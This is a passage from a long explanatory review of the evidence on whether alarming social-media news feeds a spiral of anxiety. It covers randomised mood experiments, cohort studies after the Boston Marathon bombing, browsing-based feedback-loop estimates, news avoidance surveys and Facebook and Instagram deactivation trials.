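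This is the opposite of escalation, but the starting videos were mostly neutral and contained little anger, so the test doesn't show what YouTube recommends after someone watches a frightening clip of a missile strike. A related audit, *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025), also found that anger declined and joy increased over successive YouTube recommendations, for both short and long videos.

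The political results are probably a better guide to war news than the mental-health results. They suggest that if someone watches and likes every war clip, such clips could become a large part of the feed within a day or two, then level off. In the Washington Post's analysis, political videos were also as easy to get rid of as cat videos. Mental health may be unusual because it is often a lasting personal concern, whereas many people follow a war only while something is happening.

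But war news differs from all these subjects in ways that could make escalation more likely. A war can become more violent from one day to the next, so the available clips may become more frightening even if the ranking never changes. Platforms also have less reason to remove a genuine report of an air strike than a video that encourages self-harm. And Amnesty found very few darker videos when it looked for them with its American accounts, whereas someone looking for more frightening clips in the week after an invasion would find many.

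## Does alarming content make people more anxious?

Alarming content can dampen people's mood within minutes, but the evidence that it leaves them more anxious days or weeks later is much weaker. Brief worry is common. In Milli's study of Twitter, people said a fifth of the tweets in their chronological feeds made them at least slightly anxious. Worry that fades by bedtime can drive a spiral for only one evening, so a spiral can build over weeks through the user's mood only if some of the anxiety lasts until she next opens the app.

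### A few minutes of bad news

The most reliable way to test whether alarming content changes people's mood is to decide at random who sees it. *Brief exposure to social media during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buchanan, Aknin and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments. Some participants saw news about Covid-19, some saw acts of kindness inspired by the pandemic, and others went straight to questions about their mood. In the first study, with 299 participants, the news came from a live Twitter feed, which people viewed for at least two minutes. In the second, with 603, a YouTuber whom the participants already followed reacted to Covid stories for a little over four minutes.

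This table compares people who saw the news with people who saw nothing:

| Outcome | Twitter feed | YouTube video |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 0.42 SD lower | 0.40 SD lower |
| Negative feelings | 0.24 SD higher (not significant) | 0.21 SD higher (not significant) |
| Optimism | 0.11 SD lower (not significant) | 0.28 SD lower |

The news reduced people's positive feelings. Negative feelings were slightly higher in both studies, by similar amounts, so the news may have a small effect on them that neither study was large enough to confirm. The questionnaire combined all negative feelings into one score, so the results don't show whether anxiety in particular went up.

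Participants described their mood only once, immediately after the news. The drop in good feelings could have lasted all day or only a few minutes. Trials in which people quit social media run for much longer, but participants lose their friends' posts along with the bad news.

Buchanan and colleagues suggest that longer and repeated exposure could add up to serious harm. That is plausible, but people might also get used to bad news. The four-minute video lowered positive feelings no more than the two-minute feed did, but they differed in too many other ways for this to be a fair test of length.

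Content about acts of kindness caused no such drop in mood, so the drop was probably due to what the news contained, not just the time spent looking at a screen. But participants couldn't choose what to watch. Someone using a real feed can scroll past an upsetting report or keep watching similar ones for an hour.

Experiments with more graphic material rarely measure anxiety either. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024), in *It matters what you see*, note that most experiments on violent media used fictional violence from video games. The few that used real images mainly asked how unpleasant people found them, or how much anger and disgust they felt, rather than how distressed they were afterwards. People may respond differently to real and fictional violence. In one experiment, researchers put false Hollywood copyright notices on some bloody pictures and told viewers these were fake. Women rated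 the "fake" pictures as negatively as the real ones, but men rated them less negatively.

Brain-scanning research provides some evidence that very disturbing footage can affect people after it ends. Traumatic footage activated brain circuits involved in fear, and people with more of this activity were more likely to have flashbacks later. Most items in a news feed are much milder than this footage.

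### Two months with a news feed

Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News*, followed people for longer but couldn't choose who saw the news. They identified Bluesky users who had engaged with a feed called "News", for example by bookmarking it or commenting on one of its posts, and compared them with users who never had. They matched the two groups on 520 characteristics from before the news users first engaged with the feed, including how often people posted, which phrases they used and how distressed their language seemed. The abstract gives 81,345 news users and 83,711 others, but the methods section swaps the two numbers.

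After the news users engaged with the feed, their writing showed 36 per cent more anxiety, 28 per cent more stress and 51 per cent more depression than the comparison group's, but 41 per cent less loneliness. Signs of anxiety increased sharply at first, then partly subsided and levelled off over the next two months. If this was a real change in mood, it looks more like people adjusting to the news than a runaway spiral.

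The News feed showed the latest headlines from established news organisations, newest first, so the results concern news and not engagement-based ranking. They also don't isolate alarming news, because the feed covered politics and public affairs in general.

Pal's team estimated how these users felt by using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, instead of asking them. The classifiers had learned from posts in Reddit forums about anxiety, depression, loneliness and similar problems. They could mistake talk about bad news for distress. For example, if the woman with the phone writes that people near the border are afraid and can't sleep, she is using the vocabulary of an anxiety forum to describe other people's anxiety.

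The apparent fall in loneliness could have a similar explanation. News users wrote "they" and "them" 91 per cent more than the comparison group, and "I" and "me" 6 per cent less. People write this way about public affairs, and such posts may look less lonely even if the writer is just as lonely as before. The researchers also counted anxious words, which might have helped to check the classifier, but their table of main results covers only angry, sad, positive and negative words.

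The matching may also have missed an important difference. After their first engagement with the feed, news users wrote about two comments a day, compared with about one every four days in the other group. The news may have given them more to talk about, or they may have been getting more involved in Bluesky anyway and come across the News feed as a result. The researchers matched people on how often they posted, but don't list commenting or quoting among the matched characteristics.

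Pal and colleagues also report that each feed a person bookmarked was associated with a much larger rise in anxiety than each comment they wrote. They suggest that platforms encourage people to discuss the news instead of passively reading it. But counting bookmarks against comments is a poor way to compare reading with talking, because one bookmark can bring someone hundreds of headlines, while one comment responds to a single post. People who bookmarked more feeds also used fewer angry and negative words, which would be surprising if bookmarking made them more distressed.

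### Comparing people with themselves

An anxious person may read more bad news than a calm one for many reasons, and matching can't account for all of them. Another approach is to look for within-person effects, which are changes relative to the same person's usual level. If a woman's anxiety rises in the weeks when she sees more alarming content than usual, her personality can't explain the rise, because it was the same in the other weeks.

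For *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) recorded what 145 American adults saw on their phones over a year. An app took a screenshot every five seconds while participants used their phones, producing 111 million images. Software rated each image for valence, from negative to positive, and arousal, from calm to exciting. Participants also filled in questionnaires about depression and anxiety roughly every two weeks.

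When the content on people's screens was more negative than usual for them, they tended to report slightly more depression at the next survey. On average, anxiety showed no such link. The coefficient was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.18, so the data are consistent with a small effect in either direction.

For anxiety, the effect of negative content depended on how exciting it was. The table shows what the study's coefficients imply for a day when someone's screen was one standard deviation more negative than usual. "Calmer" and "more exciting" also mean a difference of one standard deviation:

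| Content that day | Change in depression score (0 to 60) | Change in anxiety score (20 to 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Calmer than usual | +0.52 | +0.21 |
| As exciting as usual | +0.36 | −0.01 |
| More exciting than usual | +0.20 | −0.23 |

Negative content was therefore associated with more anxiety when it was calm, and with slightly less when it was exciting. This fits poorly with the idea of a doom spiral, because a clip of a missile strike is both negative and exciting. The pattern seems more consistent with someone in a low mood scrolling through dreary material.

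The changes are also tiny. A fifth of a point would hardly be noticeable on a scale from 20 to 80, and people's anxiety scores typically varied by about five points for reasons the model didn't account for. But the anxiety questionnaire measures a person's general tendency to feel tense or worried, so it may be slow to reflect a bad week.

The average link between negative content and anxiety was small, but it varied widely between people, with an estimated standard deviation of 1.94 points. If that variation follows a normal distribution, then for about one person in six, a day one standard deviation more negative than usual would go with an anxiety score at least about two points higher, and for a similar number, a score at least about two points lower. An alarming feed might therefore make some people more anxious while others feel no worse, or even feel better.

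The ratings have an important weakness because the software judged images by their faces, objects and scenes, and may have missed the meaning of text. It could have rated a long, frightening post about a war as calm because the post was black words on a white background. Some of the "calm" negative content may therefore have been alarming. In an earlier check, the software agreed only moderately with people about how negative a screenshot was, and somewhat more about how exciting it was. The ratings also covered everything on the phone, including email, games and private messages, so a day of negative content might have come from an argument with a sister rather than from news.

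This design rules out lasting differences between people as an explanation, but it doesn't show what causes what. Someone who loses their job may feel low and also look at bleaker things that week. Each questionnaire also asked about the preceding days, so some of the reported feelings may have come before the content that was supposed to predict them. Kelly and colleagues note that an earlier study of web browsing found influence in both directions.

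Wormwood, Lin and colleagues (2019) studied something closer to frightening news in *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*. They tested 91 adults from the Boston area up to three times around the first anniversary of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. At each visit, participants reported how much the bombing still distressed them. They also looked at pictures, including some of the bombing, while sensors measured how hard they blinked at sudden bursts of noise. People tend to blink harder when they feel threatened. The researchers then analysed articles that mentioned the marathon in four newspapers that many participants read.

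When recent articles had been more negative, participants blinked harder and reported more distress, although the result for distress was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. When there had been more coverage, they blinked less hard and reported less distress, perhaps because the anniversary coverage was fairly positive. If so, the tone of the news may matter more than the amount, and counting the hours someone spends on it could be misleading.

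But the study had only three rounds of visits, and participants may simply have been recovering. Their average distress fell from round to round, while the coverage became steadily more positive. The researchers also measured what the newspapers published but didn't check which articles each participant had read.

### The week after the Boston bombing

The bombing also led to one of the best-known studies of alarming news. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014), in *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, surveyed 4,675 American adults two to four weeks after the attack. They asked about symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge or trying not to think about the bombing, and how many hours a day people had spent on coverage of it in the week after the bombing, on television, radio, news sites, social media and in print. Stress scores averaged 43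 on a scale from 30 to 180.

The table shows how much higher the scores were after the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health, demographic differences and experience of previous disasters:

| Exposure | Difference in stress score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 hours of coverage a day, compared with less than 1.5 | +2.6 |
| 3 to 6 hours, compared with less than 1.5 | +6.4 |
| 6 hours or more, compared with less than 1.5 | +15.9 |
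| Direct exposure to the bombing, compared with none | +6.2 |

In their 2024 review, Holman and colleagues describe this study as showing that six or more hours of daily coverage predicted stress more strongly than being at the site did. But after adjustments to make the sample represent the country, only about 53 of the roughly 450 people who counted as directly exposed had been at or near the site. Most of the others had someone close to them who was there. The study therefore provides little evidence about how heavy viewing compares with seeing a bomb go off.

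Six hours of media use could also include time counted twice, because the researchers added up the hours for each kind of media. Someone who spent three hours reading about the attack with the radio news on could have counted as a six-hour user. By this measure, about a quarter of the sample fell into the heaviest group. Only 4.5 per cent of the sample had high acute stress. The heaviest users had more than nine times the lightest users' odds of high acute stress, but the estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 24 times.

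The results don't prove that the coverage caused the stress. People who were badly shaken on the day of the bombing might have watched the news all week for that reason. Holman and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that stress led people to watch more coverage, which in turn increased their stress. Roxane Silver, one of the three researchers, emphasized that the findings were not causal, according to The Conversation.

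For most participants, the researchers had pre-attack records of diagnosed anxiety or depression and of how much television each person usually watched. Neither accounted for the result. But an earlier diagnosis doesn't show how frightened someone was on the afternoon of the bombing. Participants also reported their viewing hours from memory weeks later, and distressed people may have recalled more hours.

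Surveys that follow people over time show more convincingly whether the exposure or the anxiety came first. The 2024 review by Holman and colleagues reports that people who saw bloody images more often after the Boston bombing had more post-traumatic stress symptoms six months later and were more afraid of future terrorism, even after the researchers accounted for total hours of coverage. People who watched more television coverage in the week after the September 11 attacks had a larger increase in symptoms over the next three years.

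Symptoms that appear later can't have caused the earlier viewing, but something else could have led to both. For example, Americans who chose to watch at least part of an Islamic State beheading video in 2014 were more likely to have experienced violence and were more afraid of terrorism. Experiencing violence might make someone both more likely to watch such a video and more fearful, regardless of the video's effect. The same team's three-year study of several attacks looked at whether distress after one attack led people to watch more coverage of the next.

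In *Media exposure predicts acute stress and probable acute stress disorder*, a survey in China early in the Covid-19 outbreak, people who spent more time on news about the virus reported more acute stress, a result similar to the Boston study's. It is even harder to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the event in an epidemic, because people facing a greater risk have more reason both to worry and to check for updates.

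### What a single survey can't establish

Most research on doomscrolling relies on surveys that question people only once. For *Doomscrolling evokes existential anxiety and fosters pessimism about human nature*, Shabahang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 620 students in Iran and 180 in the United States. In both countries, students who doomscrolled more had more existential anxiety, which covers worries about death, emptiness and guilt. In *The creeping influence of doomscrolling*, Reynolds (2024) calls the link moderate.

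The paper's survey can't show whether doomscrolling changed what students thought or felt. Grim posts may have made students think more about death, but students who already thought about death a lot may have looked for grim posts, and a bereavement could have led to both. Asking more students the same questions on the same day would measure the link more precisely, but it wouldn't help to choose between these explanations.

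The survey also didn't record what the students had been reading. Reynolds notes that too much election news may make someone feel bad but is unlikely to traumatise them, while images of war might. The survey can't show whether a recommender system chose the posts or the students looked for them.

In Iran, students who doomscrolled more also tended to dislike other people slightly more, but the link wasn't statistically significant in the United States. This may reflect a real cultural difference, but the American group was less than a third as large, so a link of the same size would have been harder to detect.

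Researchers can also reverse the supposed cause and effect without collecting new data. *'I cannot see ahead'*, a survey of earthquake survivors in Türkiye, reports that distress predicts doomscrolling, while other surveys report that doomscrolling predicts distress. These findings are compatible because "predicts" here means only that the two are correlated, and a correlation is the same in both directions.

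Li and Yin combined 12 results on doomscrolling and anxiety, mostly from surveys of this kind, and found an average correlation of 0.35. At that correlation, someone who scores one standard deviation above average for doomscrolling would typically score about a third of a standard deviation above average for anxiety. Li and Yin rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Results varied so much that a similar new study could plausibly find a correlation as low as 0.08 or as high as 0.58.

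Some of the correlation may even come from the definition of doomscrolling, since someone who reads the same posts for just as long but stays calm doesn't count as a doomscroller. Doomscrollers are therefore people whom bad news upsets, and comparing them with everyone else can't show how the same posts would affect the average reader.

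## Does anxiety send people back for more, or do they turn away?

Anxiety seems to send some people back to alarming news and drive others away from it, and on average it appears to draw people back only weakly. *Media consumption and psychological distress among older adults in the United States* notes that few studies have tested whether anxiety draws people back, yet a doom spiral can't exist unless it does. If someone goes to bed shaken by war clips but opens the app the next morning to look at recipes, her anxiety hasn't affected her feed.

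Uncertainty about a threat can keep people checking the news, but looking for reassurance there can backfire. *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress* (Thompson, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research on the September 11 attacks. People who thought the media provided useful information watched more of the coverage, and that viewing was associated with increased distress over time.

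### From one attack to the next

Thompson and colleagues followed 4,165 American adults for three years, all of them from the survey that Holman, Garfin and Silver began after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. They questioned people within weeks of the bombing, six months later and around its second anniversary. The last survey began in June 2016, five days after a mass shooting killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida. The table shows how closely the answers were related:

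| Earlier answer | Later answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of bombing coverage | Post-traumatic stress symptoms at six months | 0.33 |
| Symptoms at six months | Worry about future events at two years | 0.44 |
| Worry at two years | Hours of Orlando coverage | 0.23 |
| Symptoms at six months | Hours of Orlando coverage | 0.29 |
| Hours of bombing coverage | Hours of Orlando coverage | 0.39 |

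The researchers then used path analysis, which fits several regressions at once, and found that these links formed a chain. Symptoms and worry each predicted how much Orlando coverage people watched, and people who watched more of it also reported more acute stress. The path from bombing coverage through symptoms to worry had a coefficient of 0.12, so someone whose viewing of that coverage was one standard deviation above average would be 0.12 standard deviations more worried two years later by that route.

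The strongest earlier predictor of how much people watched in 2016, though, was how much they had watched in 2013. Someone who keeps a news channel on all day will probably do so after any attack, frightened or not. The path analysis accounted for this habit, and the published correlations allow a rough estimate of how much it matters. Among people who had watched the same amount of bombing coverage, those with symptoms one SD higher would have watched about 0.18 SD more of the Orlando coverage. Multiplying 0.18 by the 0.33 correlation between bombing coverage and symptoms gives 0.06, or about 15 per cent of the 0.39 correlation between bombing coverage and Orlando coverage. Someone who took in almost seven more hours of bombing coverage a day would take in about 13 more minutes a day after Orlando through the effect of symptoms.

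The results for Bostonians in the sample also suggest that habit matters more than distress. They watched more coverage of the bombing than other people (a correlation of 0.19), presumably because it had happened in their city. Three years later, they watched no more coverage of the Orlando shooting than anyone else (−0.03). If a burst of alarming coverage reliably made people watch more the next time, the Bostonians might have watched a little more of the Orlando coverage, although they may differ from other Americans in ways that hide the effect.

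A diagnosis of anxiety or depression from before the bombing also had almost no correlation with hours of coverage watched for either attack, though people with such a diagnosis reported more acute stress after Orlando. In an interview with Akpan (2019), *Coverage of mass killings is bad for mental health*, Thompson says that people who were already struggling before the attacks were not driving the cycle. Fear of a particular kind of event may bring people back more than an anxious temperament does.

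The researchers added some paths to their model after seeing where it fitted the data badly, which makes the final fit less impressive. The hours of coverage could again include time counted twice, and many participants reported a total of more than 24 hours a day. The coverage also included television, radio and newspapers, so the cycle the study examines could occur without any ranking system.

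For her dissertation, *Psychological Implications of Indirect Media Exposure to Collective Traumas*, Thompson surveyed 1,427 adults in Florida in the days before Hurricane Irma made landfall and again about a month later. People who expected before landfall that the hurricane would traumatise them tended to have more symptoms afterwards, and exposure to media coverage explained part of that link, even after adjusting for how badly the storm had affected them. This fits the idea that dread leads people to the news, although people with more to lose from a hurricane also have better reasons to follow the forecast.

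### Mood and browsing, minutes apart

A spiral on a phone would have to work much faster than one that takes three years. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, tested what happens within a single session. In their first study, people browsed the web for 20 minutes a day on five days. In the second, a different group browsed once for 30 minutes. Participants rated their mood from "very unhappy" to "very happy" before and after each session, then shared their browsing history. Software measured how many of the words on each page were on a list of strongly negative words, such as "despise" and "danger".

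People who were unhappier before browsing went on to read slightly more negative pages. Those who read more negative pages were slightly unhappier afterward, even after the researchers adjusted for their mood at the start. Both results appeared in both studies, of 164 and 400 people. The link from mood to browsing only just reached statistical significance each time, so one study alone would have been weak evidence for it.

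In their third study, Kelly and Sharot had 55 people read two very negative web pages and 47 people read two neutral ones, then let all of them browse freely for ten minutes. The negative pages lowered people's mood. On the pages that the negative group then chose, about 3.4 per cent of the words were strongly negative, compared with 2.6 per cent for the neutral group, a difference of 0.44 SD.

This is the most direct evidence that bad news leads people to more bad news, but Kelly and Sharot didn't assign each person to a group at random. They recruited the two groups with identical advertisements within 35 minutes of each other. They also excluded 37 of the 139 participants because their browsing produced too little text to analyse. Participants chose what to browse after reading the assigned pages, so the reading could have affected who was excluded.

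Mood may not explain the result either. Someone who has just read about a murder trial might look up the verdict out of curiosity, without feeling any worse. The study can't distinguish this from people seeking out gloomy material because they feel low, since the same pages would prompt the curiosity and lower the mood. It also measured happiness, not anxiety. Sadness and fear may well have different effects on what people read next, as they did on which headlines people clicked at Upworthy.

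### How strong is the loop?

Kelly and Sharot describe their results as a feedback loop, and their figures allow a rough estimate of its gain. The coefficients are standardised, meaning that they express both mood and browsing in SDs. In the second study, a mood one SD worse than average went with pages 0.097 SD more negative, and pages one SD more negative went with a mood 0.093 SD worse. Multiplying the two shows how much of an initial drop in mood comes back after one session:

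| Link | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| From worse mood to more negative pages | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| From more negative pages to worse mood | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| **Once round the loop** | **0.0036** | **0.0090** |

With a loop gain of 0.009, the ten extra clips that a war added to the woman's feed would lead to about a tenth of a clip more, which is less than 1 per cent of the original increase.

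The true gain could be much higher. Counting negative words is a crude way to measure how upsetting a page is, and one mood rating is a crude measure of how someone feels. Errors like these usually make a link look weaker than it is, and the calculation multiplies two such links. If both were three times as strong, the gain would be nine times as large, at about 8 per cent. Even without measurement error, the statistical uncertainty in the second study allows for a gain of around 3 per cent.

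The true figure could also be lower, because these figures come from correlations. A bad day at work, for example, might make someone both unhappy and inclined to read complaints about bad employers, which would explain some of the apparent loop.

The sessions were also short, and the calculation counts the effect of each one only once, although a low mood can last. If nine-tenths of the effect carried over from one session to the next, a gain of 0.009 per session would eventually build up to 0.09. If only half carried over, it would reach 0.018.

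The third study implies a higher figure. Its negative pages were at least 2.5 SD more negative than the average page, and people's later browsing was 0.44 SD more negative. Dividing 0.44 by 2.5 gives a gain of about 0.18, which would turn ten extra clips into about twelve. This is probably too high, because individual pages vary more than people's averages, so an SD is a bigger unit for pages. The figure also includes anything people looked up out of curiosity, and covers only the first ten minutes.

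The software could read only the text of public web pages, so these figures don't measure social media feeds. It missed images, videos and most of what people see after logging in to a social network. The results held when Kelly and Sharot removed participants who had visited social networks. They suggest that recommendation algorithms might strengthen the loop by learning from people's past behaviour, but they had no data to test this conjecture. The loop would be stronger than on the open web if a feed responded to a slightly gloomier choice with much gloomier suggestions, and weaker if it responded with something unrelated, such as cooking videos.

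### People who turn away

Many people respond to bad news by avoiding it. Each year the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, asks people whether they actively try to avoid the news. According to its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 42 per cent of respondents across 48 countries and territories do so sometimes or often, compared with 29 per cent in 2017. The figure is at least 60 per cent in Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey. The share of people who say they are very or extremely interested in news has also fallen, from 59 per cent in 2021 to less than 46 per cent now.

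People often give their mood as a reason for avoiding the news. *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026) summarises the previous year's survey, in which 39 per cent said the news made them feel worse, 31 per cent felt worn out by the amount of it, and 30 per cent mentioned too much coverage of war and conflict. This is the opposite of what the doom spiral predicts, which is that feeling worse brings people back for more.

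News avoidance can also rise during a crisis. In 2026 it increased by 7 percentage points in Denmark and 9 in Norway. The Reuters Institute thinks the crisis over Greenland's future, which escalated during the survey, probably contributed. But the news in Norway was also full of two royal scandals, and people there may have avoided it because they were tired of those.

Records of what people actually read show a similar pattern. *Stress Bytes* (Belal, Luong and colleagues, 2025) tracked the browsing of German internet users for seven months and asked them about stress up to six times. People who had spent more time on news in the two days before a survey reported less stress. Each extra hour was associated with a stress score about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 40, both on phones and on computers. Time spent on news over the previous 30 days had no clear link to stress.

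News may have calmed these people, but it is at least as likely that weeks of strain had left them with less time for the news or less interest in it. The stress questions covered the past month, while the browsing data covered only the last two days. The news category also included sports sites and a women's magazine, so an hour of "news" may not have contained anything alarming.

People who say they avoid the news may still see it. The survey asks whether people are "actively trying" to avoid news, and a doomscroller who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls a news app could truthfully say yes. Someone could also check the news constantly in the first days of a war and avoid it by the third week. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, most users say they generally see news while they are there for other reasons. The woman with the phone opened the app to see her friends' posts, so she would have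 seen the missile strike even if she had given up newspapers the year before.

When people turn away from upsetting clips, the feed's response depends on how they do it. Skipping war clips can lead the feed to show fewer of them, but someone who closes the app at the first upsetting clip gives the software much less to learn from and may see similar clips the next day.

### Who doomscrolls?

Researchers usually identify doomscrollers with a questionnaire. Sharma, Lee and Johnson introduced the best-known one, the 15-item Doomscrolling Scale, in *The Dark at the End of the Tunnel* and tested it on groups of 401 and 502 social media users. Other researchers have since produced a four-item version and several translations. Among 30 reports that Li and Yin compared, 14 used the full scale, nine used a short version and four used another questionnaire, the Social Media Doomscrolling Scale.

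People answer the scales by rating how far they agree with a series of statements. One statement, which the British Psychological Society quotes from a study of Iranian and American students, begins, "I have the urge to view more and more negative content". Agreeing with it shows that people feel an urge to go back for more, but not whether anxiety caused the urge or whether they act on it.

There is no reliable figure for how many people doomscroll heavily, because researchers have not agreed on what score on the doomscrolling scales indicates a problem. Some might count everyone more than one standard deviation above the average as a heavy doomscroller. If scores follow a bell curve, that will always be about one person in six, however much or little the group doomscrolls.

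It is also hard to say who these people are. The World Economic Forum's 2022 summary of the Florida research reports that men and younger people doomscroll more. Yet according to the Reuters Institute, young people seem to avoid the news about as often as everyone else, with 42 per cent doing so sometimes or often. Many of the later studies used groups of students or young adults that were 70 to 80 per cent women, and more of these studies came from Türkiye than from any other country. They are a poor guide to how common doomscrolling is among groups such as retired men in Canada.

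Self-reports can also mislead, because people lose track of what they do on their phones. In interviews for *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of sessions that people later regretted, one participant described thinking two minutes had passed, then checking the time. Another remembered an errand only after three hours of scrolling. Participants also used "doomscrolling" to mean scrolling in general, as when one described putting off a commitment because "I deserve a break". Someone who uses the word that way might report a lot of doomscrolling without having seen much alarming news.

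Anxiety may distort the answers. A worried person might remember last night's grim posts and forget the dull ones, and so report more doomscrolling than a calm person with an identical feed. Recording what appears on people's screens would avoid this problem. The phone study by Kelly, Chi and colleagues did this to test the mood step, but it didn't test whether people's anxiety changed what they looked at next.

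### Could a small group be caught?

A small group could be caught in a strong loop even if the average effect is close to zero. Suppose a war adds ten alarming clips a day to the feeds of 100 people. Worry has no effect on what 60 of them watch. Another 35 start skipping such clips, which gives them a loop gain of −0.3. The last five can't stop watching, and their gain is 0.8. These are invented numbers:

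| Group | People | Loop gain | Extra clips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Turn away | 35 | −0.3 | 7.7 |
| Keep watching | 5 | 0.8 | 50 |
| **Average** | | **−0.065** | **11.2** |

The average gain is slightly negative, so a researcher who looked only at averages might conclude that worry drives people away from bad news. But five people would see 50 extra clips a day, five times as many as the war alone would have brought them.

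The existing averages are therefore equally consistent with a serious problem for a few people and with no such problem. Some results suggest that the effects are uneven. In Thompson's data, the average symptom score six months after the bombing was 5.1 on a scale from 4 to 20, so most people had almost no symptoms and a minority had many. People who had experienced violence before the bombing worried more about the future, and that worry predicted more viewing after Orlando. But they watched only slightly more coverage of either attack, which suggests that experience of violence affects people's feelings more than their viewing.

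Income may matter too. Belal and colleagues found that among Germans with less than €1,000 a month, each extra hour spent reading news on a computer over 30 days was associated with a stress score 0.28 points higher. Among those with more than €4,000, it was associated with a score 0.16 points lower. News about rents and energy prices may frighten people more if they can't afford higher bills. Among people who reported high stress in every survey they answered, each extra hour a month on social media apps was associated with a score 0.02 points higher, or about 0.6 points for an extra hour a day. The researchers found no such link in the sample as a whole.

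These findings could easily be flukes, because Belal's team tested many kinds of browsing in many groups, on two kinds of device and over two periods, and some of those tests would have reached significance by chance. Any single trait that seems to protect people could be a fluke too. Estes (2024), in *2024 Doctoral Awardee*, reports that among Texans who followed a lot of early coverage of Hurricane Harvey, those who trusted the media had fewer symptoms of traumatic stress over the next 14 months. Perhaps people who trust one source check fewer others, but they might also have been less anxious to begin with.

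To find out whether some people are caught in a loop, researchers would need to measure each person often enough to estimate that person's loop separately. Kelly and Sharot measured mood and browsing on at most five days per person, and Thompson's team measured viewing only twice, three years apart. A useful study might ask a few hundred people how anxious they are several times a day for a month, and record what their feeds offer and what they choose to watch. It would also need to keep track of people who delete the app partway through.

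## What happens to people's mood when they leave the feed or its ranking is switched off?

People who leave Facebook or Instagram for several weeks feel slightly better on average, but their anxiety falls so little that the drop could be due to chance. Switching off only the ranking has had no detectable effect on life satisfaction, and the main trials don't report its effect on anxiety. Unlike most of the research so far, these experiments test the steps of the loop together. If a feed has been making someone more anxious for months, taking it away should bring some relief, whichever step contributed most.

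### Paying people to leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind, which took place before the American presidential election of November 2020. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, until the day after the vote. Everyone else got $25 to stay away for only the first week, so they were back on the platform for the remaining five.

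After the week off, about 90 per cent of the second group used the platform on a typical day, the same as before the experiment. In the group that was supposed to stay away, 15 to 20 per cent still used it on a typical day, and the results adjust for this.

After the election, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The table shows how much better people felt if they stayed away, in standard deviations:

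| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Happier | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.026 (not significant) |
| Less anxious | 0.028 (not significant) | 0.024 (not significant) |
| All three combined | 0.060 | 0.041 |

The combined result for Instagram was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

Anxiety changed least on both platforms. The Facebook result is like three people in every hundred moving one step down the scale, for example from feeling anxious "often" to "sometimes". Given the statistical uncertainty, the true drop on either platform could be as large as about 0.06 SD, or there could be no drop at all. Averaging the two estimates gives a drop of 0.026 SD, which would be barely significant if the two samples were independent, so a tiny real effect seems more likely than none.

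The combined improvement from leaving Facebook was about 22 per cent of the average benefit of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. It also offset more than half the dip in mood that the comparison group reported around the election.

The small average could also reflect a large benefit for a few people. If leaving Facebook lowered anxiety by half a standard deviation for 5% of people and did nothing for the rest, the average drop would be 0.025 SD, close to what the trial found. Allcott and colleagues checked whether people who felt worse at the start benefited more, and found no significant difference. But they compared the worse-off half of the sample with the better-off half, and that comparison could miss a benefit limited to 5% of people.

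The trial may also have missed the people most at risk. Fewer than 1 per cent of those invited took part, and people who can't stop scrolling might be the least willing to give up the platform for $25 a week. The timing of the questions could also have blurred the results. Participants answered between 4 and 18 November, so those who replied on the last day were describing two weeks away from the platform and two weeks when they could have been back on it.

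Earlier trials were much smaller and tended to find larger effects. Allcott and colleagues compared seven trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week, and calculated an average improvement in well-being of 0.11 SD. Individual results ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, and both extremes came from groups of about 150 people. The largest of the seven, with 1,955 people, took place around the French presidential election of 2022. The title of *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who leave may feel better but know less about politics. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, also supports the idea that cutting down helps, but depression is a different outcome from anxiety.

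Allcott's team also used their data to check the methods behind most research on social media and mood. They estimated the effect of Facebook and Instagram by comparing heavier users with lighter ones, and again by following the same people over time. Both methods produced estimates that differed unpredictably from the experiment's, and some showed an effect in the wrong direction. This is a good reason for caution about the surveys that link doomscrolling to anxiety, and even about studies that follow the same people over time.

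### Meta's own study

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began a deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. The results became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

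The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, Carrier Management (2025) reported. One Meta employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", according to Firstpost. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs influence what they perceive, and so didn't show what using Facebook does (quoted in Fast Company).

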